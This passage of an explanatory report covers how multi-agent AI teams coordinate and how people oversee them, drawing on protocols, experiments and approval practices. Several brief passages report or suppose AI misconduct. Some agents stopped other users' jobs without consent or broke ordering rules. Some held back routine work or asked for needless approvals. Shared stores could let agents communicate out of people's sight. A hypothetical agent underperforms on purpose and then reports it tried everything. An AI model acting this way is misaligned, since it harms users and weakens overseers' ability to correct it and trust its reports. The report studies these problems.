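"Inform" is the *performative*, which names the act. FIPA requires only this part in every message, though most messages also give a sender, a receiver and some content. The content here is a formula in a logical language. The ontology is the vocabulary that both agents must already share, including the terms "complete" and "customer-backup". If Helper A replaced "inform" with "query-if" and kept the same content, it would be asking whether the backup was incomplete.

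FIPA also standardised some longer exchanges. In its Contract Net protocol, an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the first agent chooses a bidder. Another protocol, Request-When, lets an agent ask another to do something once a condition holds. The lead agent could use it to ask Helper A to report as soon as the backup file was complete.

The receiver of such a message doesn't have to guess what the sender wants, and a program can process it quickly. But Helper A can report only what the ontology has terms for. If the ontology's designers never thought of splitting a backup across two disks, Helper A can't propose it.

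### Can anyone check what a message means?

FIPA defined its acts by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. Agent i may inform agent j that φ is true only if

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

B_i φ means i believes φ. Bif_j φ means j already has a definite belief about whether φ is true, and Uif_j φ means j at least leans one way. So the sender must believe what it says and must not think the receiver already has a view on it. The sender must also intend the receiver to come to believe φ, although it can't make the receiver do so.

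Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody can test whether an agent follows such a rule, because nobody can observe its mental state. Suppose Helper A informs the lead agent that the backup is complete, and the file turns out to be short. Helper A used "inform" correctly if it believed the backup was complete, and broke the standard if it knew about the full disk, but the lead agent receives the same message either way. Singh thought this focus on private mental states helped explain why agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still couldn't communicate with each other.

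Some software worked without the mental definitions. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a platform for building agents that use FIPA's language, did not explicitly take the meaning of the acts into account. The add-on supplied some checks, such as rejecting an "inform" message whose content was an action instead of a statement, but this check would not detect an insincere message.

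Singh proposed defining communicative acts by the public commitments they create. On this view, an agent that informs another of something commits itself to the truth of what it says. Helper A breaks that commitment if the file is short, even if it believed what it said. An observer can establish this from the messages and the file alone, as with a promise to make a backup.

Public commitments don't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. The person about to approve the switch-over may not need that distinction, because the company can't restore its data from the file either way. It matters more afterwards, when the person decides whether to use Helper A again. Someone must also define what each act commits the sender to. "The backup is complete" could commit Helper A to the claim that a full-sized file exists, or to the claim that the company can restore its data from that file.

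### From fixed forms to free text

A language-model agent can write "The backup stopped at one because the disk is full. Can I split it across two disks?" without anyone first defining the terms. The receiver can usually tell that this is both a report and a request. But ordinary language is ambiguous, and Bădică and colleagues note that it can also take a lot of computation to process and makes it easier to hide malicious instructions.

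Current protocols standardise how agents exchange such text. Google published Agent2Agent in April 2025 so that agents built by different companies could work together. In this protocol, each agent has a "card" that lists its skills. Another agent can send it a task as text, files or structured data, and the protocol defines labels for the task's state, such as working, input required, completed or failed. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. A server provides a list of tools described in ordinary language, the agent chooses one, and the server runs it and returns the result.

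Agents can also coordinate through the places where they store their work. The table shows what each method settles in advance and what an agent still has to interpret.

| Method | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA ACL | The act, the parts of a message and the official meaning of each act | Whether the sender has the required beliefs |
| Agent2Agent | How agents describe their skills, send tasks and label progress | What the text means and whether a "completed" task meets its purpose |
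| Model Context Protocol | How an agent finds and calls a tool | When to use the tool and what to conclude from the result |
| Shared files with version control | Who changed which lines, and which edits overlap | Whether edits to different files work together |
| Forum | Who wrote what, and in which order | Whether the others have read it or agree with it |
| Database | The columns, and which agent claimed a task first | What a claim obliges the agent to do |

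If Helper A marked its task "completed" in Agent2Agent, software from any company could recognise the label, but the team would still need a convention for whether "completed" means that the program has finished or that the file is usable.

Bădică and colleagues also describe Agora, a protocol that lets agents choose how to communicate in each situation. For example, two agents might use free text to work out an unusual problem and a fixed format for routine reports. In August 2025, Bădică and colleagues considered such proposals immature and doubted that they would be widely accepted, because FIPA's attempt to set a standard had failed.

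### When part of a message goes missing

Free text can lose important information and still look normal. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by deliberately damaging messages between agents. They used 100 tasks, including shopping on a website and repairing software, with three models and three ways of organising the team. Agents did each task with and without a fault. In all, 15,882 faults reached their intended messages.

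Zhou and colleagues called a failure silent if the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and later failed the task. The table shows how often failures with complete records were silent.

| Fault | Silent failures, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
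| Final evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A message that loses one part can be harder to notice than one that disappears entirely, because what remains may still make sense. Suppose Helper A reports, "The copy matches, 2,400,000 records. The backup is incomplete." If the software drops the second sentence, the lead agent receives a clear report of success, with no sign that anything is missing. A form with a required field for the backup's status would expose the gap, so some of the old languages' structure would be useful here even if the rest of the report were free text.

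However, the scoring was strict. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the agents gave the right answer but failed because they lacked the required evidence for it. The silent failures therefore include unsupported answers as well as wrong ones.

The team's organisation made a large difference to how often a fault led to failure. Zhou and colleagues looked at tasks that succeeded when nothing went wrong. In one arrangement, each agent passed its results to the next in a chain. In another, a supervisor assigned work to a worker and judged the results. When there was a fault, about 97 per cent of the tasks failed in both arrangements. In a third arrangement, which they called flat, between 37 and 62 per cent failed, depending on the model.

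The flat team had this advantage because the worker sent its evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision, as well as through the same chain the other teams used. The fault never affected the direct copy. When the fault affected an earlier message, the flat team did almost no better than the others. Removing the manager would not help a team if everyone still depended on one report.

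Agents could also recover lost information by looking again. In one set of website tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a worker's observation of the website went missing. The agents later obtained the data again in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which they never got it back all failed. Changing the model turned at most 4.5 per cent of failures into successes, whereas changing to the flat arrangement did so for 19 to 27 per cent. The three models were two modest Qwen models and a fast version of DeepSeek, so a stronger model might notice more gaps. Because the researchers introduced the faults themselves, the study doesn't show how often messages get damaged in ordinary use.

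### Building a game together

Teams can fail even when every message arrives intact. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of early language-model teams into 14 kinds, grouped under poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. Models have since improved a great deal, but some of these problems remain. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of 3 to 20 agents tasks in an online role-playing game. The tasks took more than 50 rounds and required different abilities. The best of the four models tested, most of them small, succeeded in 52.0 per cent of the tasks. The agents failed to communicate, confused their roles and lost track of shared plans.

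Anthropic tested stronger models on a more open-ended project in August 2026. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams, some received a list of teams to form, and some had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

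The groups differed more in how they combined their work. An agent submits code through a *pull request*, a proposed change that can be merged into the main version. With 80 agents, the group running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and the group running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests but hardly worked together. Anthropic measured what share of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. With these two models, the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files itself. Only agents using Sonnet 5 both shared files to a considerable extent and merged most of their work.

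Working in separate files prevents agents from overwriting each other, but it doesn't ensure that their parts fit together. One agent might write a fight that requires a sword while another builds a world without swords, and both changes could merge without conflict. The merge rate is therefore useful for measuring whether agents make conflicting edits, but it doesn't show whether they share a plan for the game.

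Similar agents can also get in each other's way by making the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at once, and 18 of them created a line of work named "mvp-game-loop". This tendency helps agents when they need to agree on a name, as in the naming game, but hinders them when they need to do different things. For example, both helpers in the database team might sensibly decide to start with the largest table, and so duplicate the work.

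A team can prevent this by assigning the tables or having the helpers claim them from a list. Without such an arrangement, the effects can be severe. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

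### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in the game experiment had a common goal, but agents that meet in practice often work for different people. Paliskara and colleagues mention services that let several people's agents add food to one group order or join the same workplace chat. (Agents whose instructions directly conflict raise further problems, which come later.)

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents share limited resources when each agent serves one user. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents had to get changes merged before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic,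 which meant moving someone else's routine appointment.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. For the first two settings, the scores are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
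| Computing budget | 64 | 30 |
| Merging before a deadline | 92 | 81 |
| Clinic, all facts given in one call | 83 | 71 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 |

The agents in these teams could send each other messages. Without messaging, the score for the computing budget fell to 7. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 scored 81.0 per cent without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them on the cases that both kinds of team attempted. The clinic's agents could still pass on facts through shared notes about each patient.

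As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, because the total could rise even when a user lost a job. A group's score can therefore hide behaviour that its members would object to.

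Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every group size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone. But a team may need the ranking more than the lead, because in the merging task, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

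In the clinic, agents often failed to act on facts they had. In 80 per cent of the cases where information was spread over several calls and Opus 5 failed to get a patient an appointment in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts. The team's overall success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on facts they heard from someone other than the patient, and make the booking before ending the call. The single agent scored 84.3 per cent, but it didn't have these instructions.

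### Sent but not read

In the fourth setting, a message could reach an agent too late to matter. Teams of users' agents placed a food order or booked a trip together, and one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

In at least 94 per cent of the teams' completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in its context when it committed to the order only 47 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The rest of the time, the message was still waiting or had never arrived. Agents that had the request in context honoured it 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent for agents that didn't have it.

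Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed orders with several changes:

| Change | Opus 5 honours the request | Sonnet 5 honours the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software blocks the order until the agent has read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Almost half of Opus 5's failures disappeared on a second try with no changes, so that row is the baseline for the others. Appointing a lead didn't help, since the lead could also order too soon. The software check helped, and it enforces a simple convention that people usually follow without being told. Written rules against ordering early and overriding other agents also helped, but agents still broke them.

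The same thing could happen if the person wrote "hold" while the lead agent was preparing the switch-over. The message would be in the log, and the person might reasonably assume the lead agent had seen it. A check for unread messages would ensure that the agent saw it, although the agent could still misunderstand it.

These experiments used simulated users, and language models judged whether agents had obtained consent. The single agent also had the advantage of seeing everyone's request, which isn't always possible because people may not want to give all their information to one agent. The results mostly show how much worse agents do when that knowledge is divided among them.

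### Coordination that nobody asked for

Agents can pass information to each other without knowing that they are in a team. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents small arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store intermediate results. The instructions described the store as each agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents.

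Two of the agents needed each other's results. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum by a number called C_A, which it hadn't received. The second had to find C_A by adding up the digits of 659838, and it needed the first agent's sum. The agents wrote their sums, 34 and 39, in the store under the names used in their tasks. Each then found the other's number and submitted 1326, the correct product.

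With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the right answer in 48 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 50 out of 50. When the agents had private stores instead of a shared one, they never succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read each other's entries in all 40 valid runs, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never did. Much of this difference depended on whether the agents wrote anything down, because they nearly always read another agent's entry once it appeared on their list.

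The researchers had told the agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". When they removed this instruction, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry fell from 50 out of 50 to 1. All the agents looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and without the instruction they had no reason to look again. In the database team, a rule that everyone must reread the status board before each step would have the same effect, even if its author didn't think of it as a rule about communication.

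The experiment doesn't show that the agents meant to communicate, since an agent may have written down its sum for its own use and then found a number it needed. The method also depends on agents using suitable names. In the run with the digits, two other agents saved unrelated results as "eighth_term", and the second result overwrote the first. One of them read the wrong value, noticed the mistake and gave its own answer. A program copying the value automatically might not have noticed. When the second researcher reworded the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success fell to 13 out of 50, though differences in the software may explain part of the drop.

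Any storage that several agents can write to could become a message channel, even if nobody intended it as one. This can help a team, but it can also let agents communicate where people aren't looking.

### A thousand agents and one proof

By contrast, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that finished a difficult project, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The agents reproduced a result that a researcher and dozens of agents had first obtained in September 2026.

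The team had few conventions. One agent, the lead, had to divide up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The helpers had to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Helpers wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and submitted completed proofs to a shared repository, where an automatic grader checked them.

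The team finished in 28.7 hours. The September project had taken 11 days, generated roughly 6 billion tokens, and produced 13 million lines of code. The larger team used a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. No researcher directed its work, though the software reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to continue.

The team had more help than the comparison suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that it started with 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones. It also had the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the September project, and it used a newer model. We can't tell from one successful run which of these mattered most, or whether the agents would have succeeded without a lead or a database.

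The earlier project suggests that the agents needed some shared record. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on and showed which ones were ready to work on. In the later run, an ordinary database served much of the same purpose.

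### Why so few conventions were enough

Agents can share the work of a mathematical proof more easily partly because its parts have exact boundaries. If one helper proves a lemma, a small result used in a larger proof, another can use it without understanding how it was proved. This is close to the condition in SharedPlans theory that partners must believe there is *some* way for a teammate to do its part. With Lean, they don't have to trust the teammate's claim, because the grader has checked the proof.

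The grader also makes careless reports less harmful. A helper can mark a proof with a gap as "done" in the database, but the grader will reject it. The game project had no automatic way to reject a confusing interface or a boring fight, so code could merge and run correctly and still make the game worse.

Mistakes in a proof waste time but do little other harm. If two helpers prove the same lemma, one of them has done unnecessary work. If a proof fails, the team can discard it and try again, since nothing outside the project has changed in the meantime. At the clinic, by contrast, an appointment given to one patient wasn't available to another, and booking too late was as bad as not booking at all.

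Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities gives some support to this explanation. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 software projects and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. When the team used Mythos Preview, it found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but they were told to search only the core parts of each project. Within those parts, the two methods seemed about equally efficient.

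The team's agents built their own tools and specialised, so the forum may have helped them choose where to look. But if one agent missed a flaw, the rest could still find others, so a task like this can benefit from communication without depending on it. Paliskara and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues that is consistent with this. In 260 controlled comparisons, coordination between agents reduced accuracy on tasks whose steps had to follow one another.

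Copying the tables in the database move resembles the proof. To coordinate, the helpers might need only a list for claiming tables and an automatic comparison of each copy with the original, since they could delete a failed copy and start again.

The web shop's switch-over is hard to reverse. A program can check that the records match, but a formal check like Lean's can't establish whether three o'clock is an acceptable time to take the shop offline, or whether last week's backup would do in an emergency. Those questions depend on what the company wants, so the agents need to know who may answer them, and the lead agent has to read the answer before it acts.

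## Which plans, reports and approvals let people steer an agent team?

The person in charge of the database move can tell the agents what the company wants by changing their plan before they start, approving or refusing particular steps, and replying to their reports. This works only if the agents report what matters and change what they are doing when the person tells them to. Researchers who study automation described these requirements long before agents ran on language models.

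### What makes automation a team player?

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with the "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards a shared goal and keep repairing common ground. A partner who can no longer keep the agreement must tell the others, as in the theory of joint commitment. The other nine challenges describe abilities that a partner needs to keep it. The table applies all ten to the lead agent.

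| Challenge | What the lead agent must say or accept |
|---|---|
| Enter into the basic compact | "I'll coordinate the move until it's done or you release me, and I'll tell you if I can't go on." |
| Model the others' intentions | "I assume a safe copy matters more to you than finishing by three." It must accept a correction. |
| Be predictable | "I won't switch anything before you approve." |
| Be directable | It must accept "hold", even halfway through preparing the switch-over. |
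| Make its status and intentions obvious | "The backup is incomplete, and I'm waiting for Helper A." |
| Notice and interpret the others' signals | It must accept that an unanswered message may mean the person is asleep, and doesn't mean yes. |
| Negotiate goals | "We can't have a full backup and still switch at three. Which should give way?" |
| Plan together with the others | It must accept changes to the plan after work has begun. |
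| Help manage attention | It must wake the person about the backup, but leave a question about log formats until morning. |
| Keep coordination cheap | "The disk is full. The archive disk has room. May I use it?" One message is better than three. |

Matthew Johnson and colleagues' *Coactive Design* (2014) names three requirements for joint work. Observability means an agent's teammates can see the parts of its state that matter to them, so the lead agent has to report the failed backup. Predictability means they can rely on what it will do next. If the lead agent announces that it will ask for approval at a quarter to three, the person can set an alarm. Directability means they can influence what it does, so the lead agent has to take in a new instruction while there is still time to follow it.

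A team can have one of these without the others. In the group food orders described earlier, anyone could have seen a user's request in the log, but the request often reached the ordering agent too late to direct what it did. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (2026), Lindley, Burlin and colleagues similarly conclude from Johnson's work that collaborators need to understand and influence how their contributions fit together, whatever each can do alone.

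### Agreeing on a plan before work starts

Many programming agents now have a *plan mode*, in which the agent asks questions, writes a plan, and starts work only after the user approves it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a version for Excel spreadsheets. Their planning agent could read the workbook but not change it. It wrote at most seven steps of one sentence each and left out low-level technical details. Users could rewrite, delete or reorder the steps, or run only the first few and look at the result. In the database move, the person could use such a plan to put the approval after the check, or to stop the agents after the copy.

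Each of 24 people did one task with plan mode and a similar one without it. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations.

| | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Average turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Text the model generated, in tokens | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Requirements people stated only after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |
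| People satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Plan mode mainly affected when people explained what they wanted. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44 per cent of their requirements. Most people preferred using plan mode, but those who liked to look at a spreadsheet and then change their minds were less keen. The finished workbooks were much the same with or without plan mode.

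Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan in any way, and only 2 edited it directly, yet 14 spoke well of being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such features have value even when nobody uses them. That may be true for a household budget, where feeling in control makes the work more pleasant. But in the database move, an edit button protects the data only if the person uses it when the plan is wrong. The spreadsheet tasks had no wrong plans to catch, because they depended on each person's preferences.

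People may also misjudge how much of a plan is their own. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who introduced each requirement in 638 conversations between people and chatbots. People set the overall direction, but the models added many of the details. When ten users saw this kind of analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

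A person who asked for "a safe move tonight" might therefore approve a plan without noticing that the lead agent had chosen the disk, the time and the meaning of "safe". The lead agent could mark these choices as its own. The spreadsheet agent did something similar when a user skipped one of its questions. It stated in the plan what it had assumed.

### Do people notice a bad plan that looks plausible?

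In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking flights. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task. Some participants could edit the plan, and others had to accept it unchanged. Some also checked each action before the agent carried it out, and could approve it, give feedback or choose a different action.

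The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. They counted an answer as *calibrated* if the participant trusted a plan that deserved the top mark for quality or distrusted one that didn't. Three of the six original plans had flaws, so a participant who trusted all six would have been right half the time.

Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during the work, which improved the results, but it did not make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible. These findings are compatible because someone can correct one obvious error and then trust the rest of the plan too much. Participants also found the work mentally demanding and became less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

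This last result is hard to interpret because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people considered risky, while all three sound plans were for tasks they considered safe. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan. Editing also can't improve a plan that is already correct.

Plans for several agents are harder to check because one agent's output becomes another's input. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presented such plans as diagrams, with a box for each subtask and arrows for the data passing between them. Thirteen people from a research laboratory had to correct plans that could contain errors and get the right answers to questions such as the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book.

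Everyone used two versions of the software. In the basic version, people could edit the diagram by hand or ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan. The fuller version also let them ask for changes to a selected part, and could merge or split steps automatically. The extra tools made editing less tiring but did not improve the plans. People reached the right answer in about 71 per cent of tasks with the basic version and 63 per cent with the fuller one. With 52 tasks for each version, the difference is only four tasks, too few to show that the extra tools did harm.

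More worryingly, people who knew they were supposed to correct plans still got a wrong answer about a third of the time. Some of these failures may have come from agents carrying out a good plan badly. But the participants also checked less as the session went on. They came to trust the automatic edits and, as they tired, accepted plausible results that they would have examined earlier. Most were heavy users of language models and had said they usually verify what a model tells them.

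This is the closest these experiments come to showing how often people approve something without reading it, but they don't provide a rate for ordinary work. The 14 people who left the first spreadsheet plan unchanged may have read it carefully and found nothing to fix. Still, if experts check less towards the end of a one-to-three-hour session, the person in charge of the database move is likely to check less at three in the morning.

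Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a good repair either. In a separate test without human participants, He, Kim and colleagues introduced flaws into sound plans and told a model how to fix them. When a mathematics plan lacked a step and the model rewrote the whole plan, the new plan led to the right answer 86 per cent of the time. When the model saw and rewrote only the selected part, this fell to 13 per cent, because the new part often didn't fit the rest. Rewriting the whole plan occasionally changed steps that should have stayed the same. So if the person asks the lead agent to add a test of the backup, the agent should reconsider the whole plan and list everything it changed, in case it has also moved the approval.

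### Which steps need approval?

An *approval gate* stops an agent from taking a certain step until someone agrees. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested gates in 1,482 sessions. Language models played all the humans in these sessions, with instructions to behave like a data analyst or a researcher. Each simulated human ran on the same model as the agent it worked with.

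The teams answered questions about archaeological data, such as "In which century did copper first peak?" In some sessions, the team first wrote a shared record of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. In others, certain actions required a particular member's approval. A third arrangement combined the two, with the team itself deciding which actions needed approval and from whom. The table gives average scores out of 1. An agent working alone scored 0.71.

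| Team | No added structure | Shared record | Fixed gates | Shared record and gates chosen by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and "analyst" | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and "researcher" | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Adding two partners without any structure produced the lowest score. Judging from the session logs, this may be because the agent could answer without waiting for them. In the copper task, the simulated analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to wait for it and submitted an answer that was off by about 26 centuries. In a session with gates, the agent could not write the answer until the analyst had checked its method.

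Only the three-member team improved clearly, from 0.63 to 0.76. The other differences are small given that each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. The best team scored only slightly higher than the lone agent, and it sent three times as many messages as the same team without the added structure. On a separate measure of how well the evidence supported the final answer, the lone agent did better, with 0.28 against 0.23.

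These results give some reason to think that a required check helps a team use what its members know. They are weak evidence about human approval, because a simulated analyst answers every request, doesn't get tired and has no other work to do.

Too many approval requests can make a human approver careless. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* notes that developers may have to correct agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how the company's staff limit the burden on approvers. They have agents collect their questions so a person can answer them together, repeat the necessary background, and limit how many items each person sees at once. Staff review an agent's work closely at first, then let it do more on its own, one type of task at a time. The company gives examples of this working, including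 agents that fixed 500 software bugs independently, but does not report how many mistakes got through.

For the database move, a sensible rule would let the helpers copy and delete test tables without asking, because they can repeat that work, but require a person's approval before the switch-over. The software should enforce this requirement, since an agent may overlook a written rule. The lead agent could word its request so that the person has to decide about the backup: "The copy matches. The backup is incomplete, so if the switch fails we can restore only last week's data. Switch anyway, or wait an hour?" If the request said only "Ready to switch. Approve?", a tired person might approve it without thinking.

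### When an approved plan goes out of date

Suppose the person approves the switch-over at midnight, while the backup is running normally. The backup stops at one o'clock. The approval is still in the log, so the lead agent could treat it as permission.

Lindley and colleagues found several versions of this problem in two research teams and in their own shared workspace. In the workspace, agents consulted the team's written goals first, but the researchers often changed their minds in meetings without updating the goals. Agents could also read the meeting transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and it was hard to tell which ones an agent was taking into account. In a machine-learning team, members thought they were working towards the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and they often noticed only at the next meeting. Team members said agents made this worse by producing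 more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

Lindley and colleagues describe collaboration as a cycle in which people build a shared understanding, act on it, find that their views diverge, and rebuild it. They recommend rebuilding at *consequential moments*, when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. A partner should then ask whether a goal still applies, whether later decisions have replaced it, and who still accepts it. In a database migration, these questions are needed before the switch-over but not each time another table is copied.

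To rebuild agreement, a biology team in the study had an agent ask its members questions one at a time, and they discussed each answer before moving on. Three people once gave three different answers to the same question. The discussion helped them agree, but much of it never reached the written record that the agents used.

The framework is still a proposal based on small groups, one of which consists of the researchers themselves, and nobody has yet tested whether systems designed this way make fewer mistakes. But its main recommendation is easy to apply to approvals. The midnight approval could state that it depends on a complete backup, a matching copy and a switch at three o'clock. If any of these changed, the software would cancel the approval and the lead agent would have to ask again.

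### Handing over the work

Lindley and colleagues found that when members of the biology team passed on code an agent had written, they often explained what it did but not the reasons behind it. The next person then had to guess which choices were deliberate. The same problem arises if the person goes home at two and a colleague takes over with only a note that "the switch-over is now at four". The colleague can't tell whether four o'clock is a firm limit or just the time by which the backup should be ready.

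Hospitals use a format called SBAR, which came from the US Navy, to prevent such gaps. The letters stand for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse might use it when phoning a doctor about a patient whose condition is getting worse. Helper A could use it like this:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Situation | The backup stopped at one o'clock, and the file is incomplete. |
| Background | The disk filled up. The copy is finished and its contents match. |
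| Assessment | If we switch now and something goes wrong, we can restore only last week's data. |
| Recommendation | Restart the backup on the archive disk and switch at four. You need to approve the new time. |

The headings make it harder to leave out the reason or the decision the reader has to make. They also separate what Helper A observed from what it concluded, so the colleague can accept the observations but question the conclusions. Checking whether the colleague has understood still takes a read-back or a paraphrase.

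Surgical teams use checklists to make sure members share critical information before they go ahead. Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, drew on this practice and on flight crew training. They tested teams of three simulated robots, each controlled by a model that can interpret images. The robots had to decide whether to go ahead with an action or hold. In one task, they were about to serve a sandwich. One robot knew that black dots on fruit mean it has spoiled, but only another robot could see the tomato.

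When the robots could talk however they liked, they often failed to put such facts together. Their procedure, HUDDLE, divides the discussion into stages. The database team could follow them before the switch-over:

1. *Grounding*: members ask about what they can't see. The lead agent asks whether the backup is complete.
2. *Share*: everyone reports the relevant facts they hold, in at most three statements, before anyone votes. Helper A reports that the backup stopped.
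3. *Assess*: each member marks every condition as satisfied, failed or unknown, using only reported evidence. The copy is satisfied, the backup has failed, and the person's approval is unknown.
4. *Discuss*: members compare their assessments and revise their votes.
5. *Challenge* (optional): if a minority still wants the more cautious option, the others ask it to confirm. If it does, the team holds.

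HUDDLE raised accuracy in all four settings, by up to 42 percentage points. Giving the robots more rounds to talk, or telling them to share everything, did not consistently improve accuracy. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, already made almost no mistakes in the household tasks without HUDDLE. In a harder hospital task, where the team had to decide whether a patient could safely have an MRI scan, HUDDLE raised their accuracy by 8 and 17 points.

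The hospital results also show the limits of getting everyone to speak. Among wrong decisions by the other models, the share in which a robot never passed on a necessary fact fell from 89 to 34 per cent, but the share in which the team ignored a fact it had heard rose from 28 to 55 per cent. The hospital contained misleading notes and conflicting records, and the robots had more to sort through when they shared more information. A colleague who receives a long and complete handover at night may have the same difficulty.

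Teymoorianfard and colleagues assumed that all the robots were honest, and their procedure can't correct a robot that misreads what it sees. If Helper A mistakenly marked the backup as "satisfied", the database team could complete every stage and still make the wrong decision.

### Can the person check the report?

Anthropic's guide warns that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. If Helper A did this overnight, work would stop until someone replied, but that person would at least know what was missing.

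An agent that did worse work than it could and didn't say so would be harder to notice. Suppose Helper A could split the backup across two disks but doesn't try, then reports, "I tried everything to save the backup."

Reading the report wouldn't expose hidden underperformance, because an agent that had honestly run out of ideas could write the same sentence. A developer could look for it by giving an agent many tasks with known solutions and checking whether it does worse on some kinds of work than on others of equal difficulty. A company that uses an agent for a single database move can't make that comparison.

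The person can still ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word, such as the automatic grader's results for the 1,000 agents working on a proof. How much the person can check this way depends on the claim.

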